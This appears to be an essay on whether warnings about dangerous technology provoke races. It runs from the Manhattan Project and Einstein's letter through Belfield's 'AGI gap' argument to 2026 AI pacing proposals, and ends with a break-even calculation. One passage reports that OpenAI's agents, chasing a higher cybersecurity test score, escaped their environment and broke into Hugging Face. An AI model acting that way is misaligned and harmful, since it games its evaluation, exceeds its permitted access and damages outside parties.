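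The Americans did not know this. In April 1941 a Princeton physicist had passed Briggs a message from Berlin that many German physicists were working on a uranium bomb under Heisenberg and that the Americans should hurry. The message added that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work, but this was hardly reassuring. As late as June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that he did not really know how far the Germans had got and still worried that they were ahead. The fear seemed to be confirmed when the Germans quickly rebuilt a plant in Norway after Allied attacks, as HistoryNet notes. The plant made heavy water, which slows neutrons in a reactor.

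Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that the British knew by the summer of 1942 that Germany was not racing to build a bomb, and failed to share this with their allies. A senior Norwegian at the heavy water plant had told them that its shipments went only to a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, which suggested small experiments. This evidence was useful but inconclusive, because heavy water is for reactors and the shipments could not show whether Germany was also separating uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls had warned that a separation plant might be too small to attract attention.

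Preston's (2017) thesis on this intelligence work describes how the Allies pieced together fragments from many sources and wrongly assumed that Germany was trying to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, eventually set up the Alsos mission to follow the Allied armies into Europe and look for evidence. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, reached Strasbourg in November 1944, soon after Allied troops took the city, and found the papers of German physicists who had worked there. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* reports that he concluded the Germans had no bomb and were unlikely to build one soon. The mission confirmed this in spring 1945, when it captured the German laboratories and scientists.

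The Germans had misjudged their opponents just as badly. The British held ten of the captured scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. According to Bernstein and Cassidy, the prisoners believed they were far ahead of the Allies and reacted with disbelief to the news of Hiroshima. They then began telling one another that they had deliberately not built a bomb for Hitler.

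### After the fear had gone

By the time Goudsmit reached Strasbourg, the bomb project no longer depended on the German threat. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, says the scientists' fear of a German bomb had begun to fade in 1943 and many had started to worry about a post-war arms race instead.

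Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined the project to stop Hitler from using a bomb. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. Rotblat also reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long with all their resources, the Germans could not be close. Anyone at Los Alamos could have worked that out without secret intelligence. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

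The security service produced a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. He showed that parts of it were invented, but the head of intelligence still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The official excuse was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

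Rotblat later asked other scientists why they had stayed. Most often they said they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. But Rotblat believed most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Forty years later, he could not promise that he would behave differently in the same situation.

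This makes it unlikely that better intelligence in 1942 would have stopped the project by itself. It might have had more effect than at the end of 1944, when good evidence that the original reason was gone persuaded one man to leave, because in 1942 the government had not yet built the factories or spent most of the money.

Szilard stayed on at the project's Chicago laboratory and tried to influence how the government used the bomb. After his meeting with Byrnes achieved nothing, he wrote a petition to President Truman in July 1945, and about seventy scientists signed it. They reminded Truman that the work had been meant to defend against a German bomb. They asked him to make the decision himself, and not to use the weapon on Japan unless Japan had been told the terms of surrender and had refused them. They also warned that if rival powers acquired such weapons without any control, American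 cities would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation".

Truman almost certainly never saw it. Belfield says Byrnes kept it from him, but in the usual account Szilard sent it through Army channels and Groves held it until the start of August. The Air Force dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August, three months after Germany surrendered.

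## Can a warning about AI speed up the race it warns of?

Belfield wrote about the atomic scientists because he thought people who worry about AI might repeat their mistake. He expected that within a few decades some of them would come to believe that a careless or hostile rival had more than about a 10 per cent chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He called this an "AGI gap". They would then call for a sprint of their own and join it. If the rival turned out not to be sprinting, they would have hastened a dangerous technology needlessly. Belfield thought the most likely version was an American project begun from fear of a Chinese one.

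### Belfield's argument

Belfield's second example of a false alarm is the "missile gap". In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the Gaither Report warned the US government that the Soviets were getting ahead in long-range missiles. The Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviets might have several hundred as early as 1959. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, believed he was helping to prevent a surprise attack. He didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, against about forty American ones. Belfield thinks the scare brought the build-up of these missiles forward by around five years.

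He also gives an example with the sides reversed. President Nixon had shut down the American biological weapons programme, but the Soviet Union assumed the Americans were cheating on the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. That was part of why it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Belfield draws three lessons. First, people should be highly confident that a rival is already sprinting before they call for a sprint or join one. He suggests watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, where computing power goes and what governments spend. Second, people should distrust demands for secrecy, because secrecy can protect a false belief. The government classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret, so most people who had believed in the missile gap went on believing in it. Similarly, Rotblat's colleagues never heard why he had left Los Alamos. Third, experts should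 not give up their power too easily, since no government can sprint without them. Belfield thinks AI researchers have already slowed American work on autonomous weapons by refusing to take part.

His cases show that mistaken races happen, but not how often, because he went looking for mistakes. He admits that governments also underestimate their rivals, as when the Americans expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. He also grants that the atomic scientists were arguably right to act as they did, given what they knew. He objects to experts who call for a crash programme and then staff it, not to experts who say that a technology is dangerous. Some people who cite Einstein suppose that his objection is broader.

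### Other lessons from the same letter

Some writers use Einstein's regret to dismiss warnings about AI altogether. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. The Spectator Australia's *Elon Musk is wrong to call for a pause* (2023) called this hysteria and quoted Einstein's remark about never lifting a finger to show how hard it is to predict the future. But Einstein and Szilard were right about the technology and wrong only about how far Germany would get. The article also argues against any moratorium because less scrupulous people would "race to fill the gap". A similar fear led Einstein to sign the letter to Roosevelt.

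The sociologist Yashwant Singh takes the letter as a model in *AI Has Its Einstein Moment. It’s Missing Everything That Came After*. He argues that the letter mattered because institutions formed around it, first the Manhattan Project and later arms control. In 1939 there was one government able to act, one recognisable enemy and a small group of scientists to mobilise. Eminent people have given plenty of warnings about AI, but hundreds of organisations are developing this general-purpose technology at once, and nobody is in a position to act on the warnings. Singh also doubts that any single disaster will force governments to respond as Hiroshima did.

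Singh is right that a warning needs somebody to receive it, but the first institution in his sequence built the bomb. Early proposals for international control failed, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not sign their first agreement limiting nuclear arms until 1972. Singh partly recognizes this problem when he points out that the Manhattan Project had to speed work up, while AI needs some way to hold it back. An AI warning that succeeded as he thinks Einstein's did would produce the sprint that Belfield fears.

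Michael Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, compares today's AI engineers with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, who saw the dangers of their work but felt powerless to limit it. He overstates the letter's effect when he says it encouraged the government to develop nuclear weapons and set off the project. The comparison is a good one, but it fits Szilard in 1945 better than Einstein in 1939, because many of the people now warning about AI are also building it.

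### How a warning could backfire

A warning could speed up a race because anyone who explains that a technology might destroy the world also explains that it is powerful, and some listeners will want it. The warning could also lead people to call for a programme of their own, if they conclude that somebody will build the technology and it had better be them.

The 1939 letter did little to publicise the idea of an atomic bomb, because it was private and German physicists had read the same journals. But it did begin to shift from a warning to a call for a programme.

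AI offers a better example of a warning that advertised the technology it warned about. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that AI far more capable than people could kill everyone. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI). Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind raise money when few investors took the idea seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

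Altman knows why he started OpenAI, so his remark is direct testimony that a warning drew people into the field. But he was also teasing one of his fiercest critics, and "more than anyone else" can't be right if it puts Yudkowsky ahead of the researchers who made neural networks work. Those researchers would probably have attracted Google's money anyway. Whether drawing these people in did harm depends on who would have led the field otherwise, since a company with no interest in safety might have been worse.

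OpenAI's early emails show worry about AI turning into a plan to build it. Many became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had decided "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He then asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran at the time, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". He wanted the technology to belong to the world.

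Google had bought DeepMind the year before. The Tech Emails Files, an index of exhibits from the case, includes an email whose writers say they share the recipient's fear that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". It also lists Altman's request to Musk for $20 million a year for three years.

The founding of OpenAI fit the pattern that Belfield described seven years later. The founders' rival was real, since DeepMind was trying to build AGI, but they responded to their fear of it by starting another laboratory. Dario Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which they meant to be safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that a careful company can pull the others towards better practices and does this best when it is in the lead, but he concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

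The evidence from governments is weaker. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department has also used social media to call for a new Manhattan Project to win the AI race, and Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* replied that the original was a cautionary tale about secrecy and rivalry. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission is to use AI for scientific research, which is well short of a crash programme to build AGI.

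Warnings about catastrophe probably did not cause any of this. The commission exists to study competition with China and could have made the same recommendation without Yudkowsky's writing. Vice President Vance did read one warning, *AI 2027*, a scenario by the non-profit AI Futures Project about a race to superintelligence, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The administration has since neither started its own sprint toward superintelligence nor tried to stop the companies' efforts. In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

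### Warnings that asked for a slowdown

Some recent warnings have asked for ways to control the pace of AI development rather than a programme to accelerate it. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

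The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that the lab employees asked for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down yet. But a week later a Deseret News columnist wrote that they had asked to slow development until humans could control the models, and that earlier calls to slow down had not "made the slightest difference". Later writers also misstated what Einstein's letter had asked for.

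This one came at a better moment. That summer a group of OpenAI's AI agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In September Amodei (2026) took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He said he had changed his mind because of the Hugging Face incident and the speed at which AI was now helping to build its successors. Slowing down had made little sense in 2023,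 he wrote, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the risks from them.

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

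So a warning can precede restraint as well as a race, though the restraint here is small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

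Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research, and suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures are not independent of the project's. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a claim that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

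Even Amodei, who argues for slowing down, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The Trump administration's Treasury is blunter in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Lifland and his colleagues would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. They would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless.

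### How visible is the rival?

The Allies learned only in late 1944 that Germany had given up on a bomb more than two years earlier. By contrast, anyone can download a leading Chinese AI model and test it. In the announcement that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The United States has a close competitor, so Belfield's main worry, that people will race against nobody, applies much less now than it did to the race with Germany in 1942.

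But Belfield wanted evidence of a rival's intentions, and a published model is evidence of a company's abilities. A Chinese company less than a year behind may be selling a product in a crowded market. Its progress doesn't show that China's government would spend whatever it took to reach AGI first, or that it would press on if the Americans slowed down. In its answer, the Treasury assumes that it would. The two governments have begun to talk, and Amodei welcomed their plan for a hotline to report AI incidents. But soon afterwards Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

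The rival's speed may also depend on the leader's. Spies in the Manhattan Project, for example, may have hastened the Soviet bomb. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley suggests that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder to use their models' outputs to train new models. If he is right, part of the Chinese threat comes from American progress, and an American slowdown would slow China somewhat too.

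The parallel is weak in another way. Belfield was imagining a future government project that would cost about $84 billion a year and that experts could refuse to support. AI companies are already racing one another, mostly for commercial reasons, and one more warning is unlikely to speed them up much.

### A break-even calculation

A simple sum shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose someone is deciding whether to warn their own government about a rival. Let *p* be the chance that the rival succeeds, *H* the harm if it does, and *q* the share of that harm which the government's response would avert. Let *a* be the chance that the warning causes a race, and *R* the harm that the race does. The warning is worth giving when

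*p* × *q* × *H* > *a* × *R*.

With the illustrative values *q* = 0.5, *H* = 100, *a* = 0.5 and *R* = 20, the expected benefit is 50*p* and the expected loss is 10. The two are equal when *p* = 0.2, so the warning is worth giving if the rival has more than a one-in-five chance of success.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *a* | Benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
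| Rival as likely as not to succeed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 10 | +15 |
| Hindsight: the rival had no chance | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Weak warning, rival as likely as not to succeed | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Weak warning, hindsight | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In hindsight, Einstein took *p* to be zero. That removes the benefit of the warning but not the harm, so the warning looks like a mistake whatever the other numbers are. But he could not have known this in 1939. If he thought Germany had an even chance of succeeding, signing was worth 15 on these figures, and what he learned in 1945 doesn't change that.

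If a warning has little effect, *q* and *a* are both small. Dividing each by ten leaves the break-even *p* at 0.2 but cuts the possible gain and loss to a tenth. This is roughly Einstein's position if Wellerstein is right that the bomb would have come at about the same time without the letter. A warning that can start a race but can't avert much harm is worse. With *q* at 0.1 and *a* still at 0.5, the break-even *p* rises to 1, so the warning is never worth giving.

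The sum also gives a value for Belfield's advice to check first. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the person could find out for certain whether the rival will succeed. They would then warn only if it will, which raises the expected gain from 15 to 0.5 × (50 − 10) = 20. Checking is therefore worth 5 if it is free and takes no time, but Frisch and Peierls thought Britain could not risk the delay.

AI changes the inputs in two ways. An American bomb could at least deter a German one. But if the danger is that people lose control of AI, building it first may not protect anyone, and the race could do as much harm as the rival. Raising *R* from 20 to 100 increases the break-even *p* from 0.2 to 1. But the AI race has already started, so a new warning is less likely to start one. If *a* is only 0.05, the break-even *p* falls to 0.1, even with *R* at 100.
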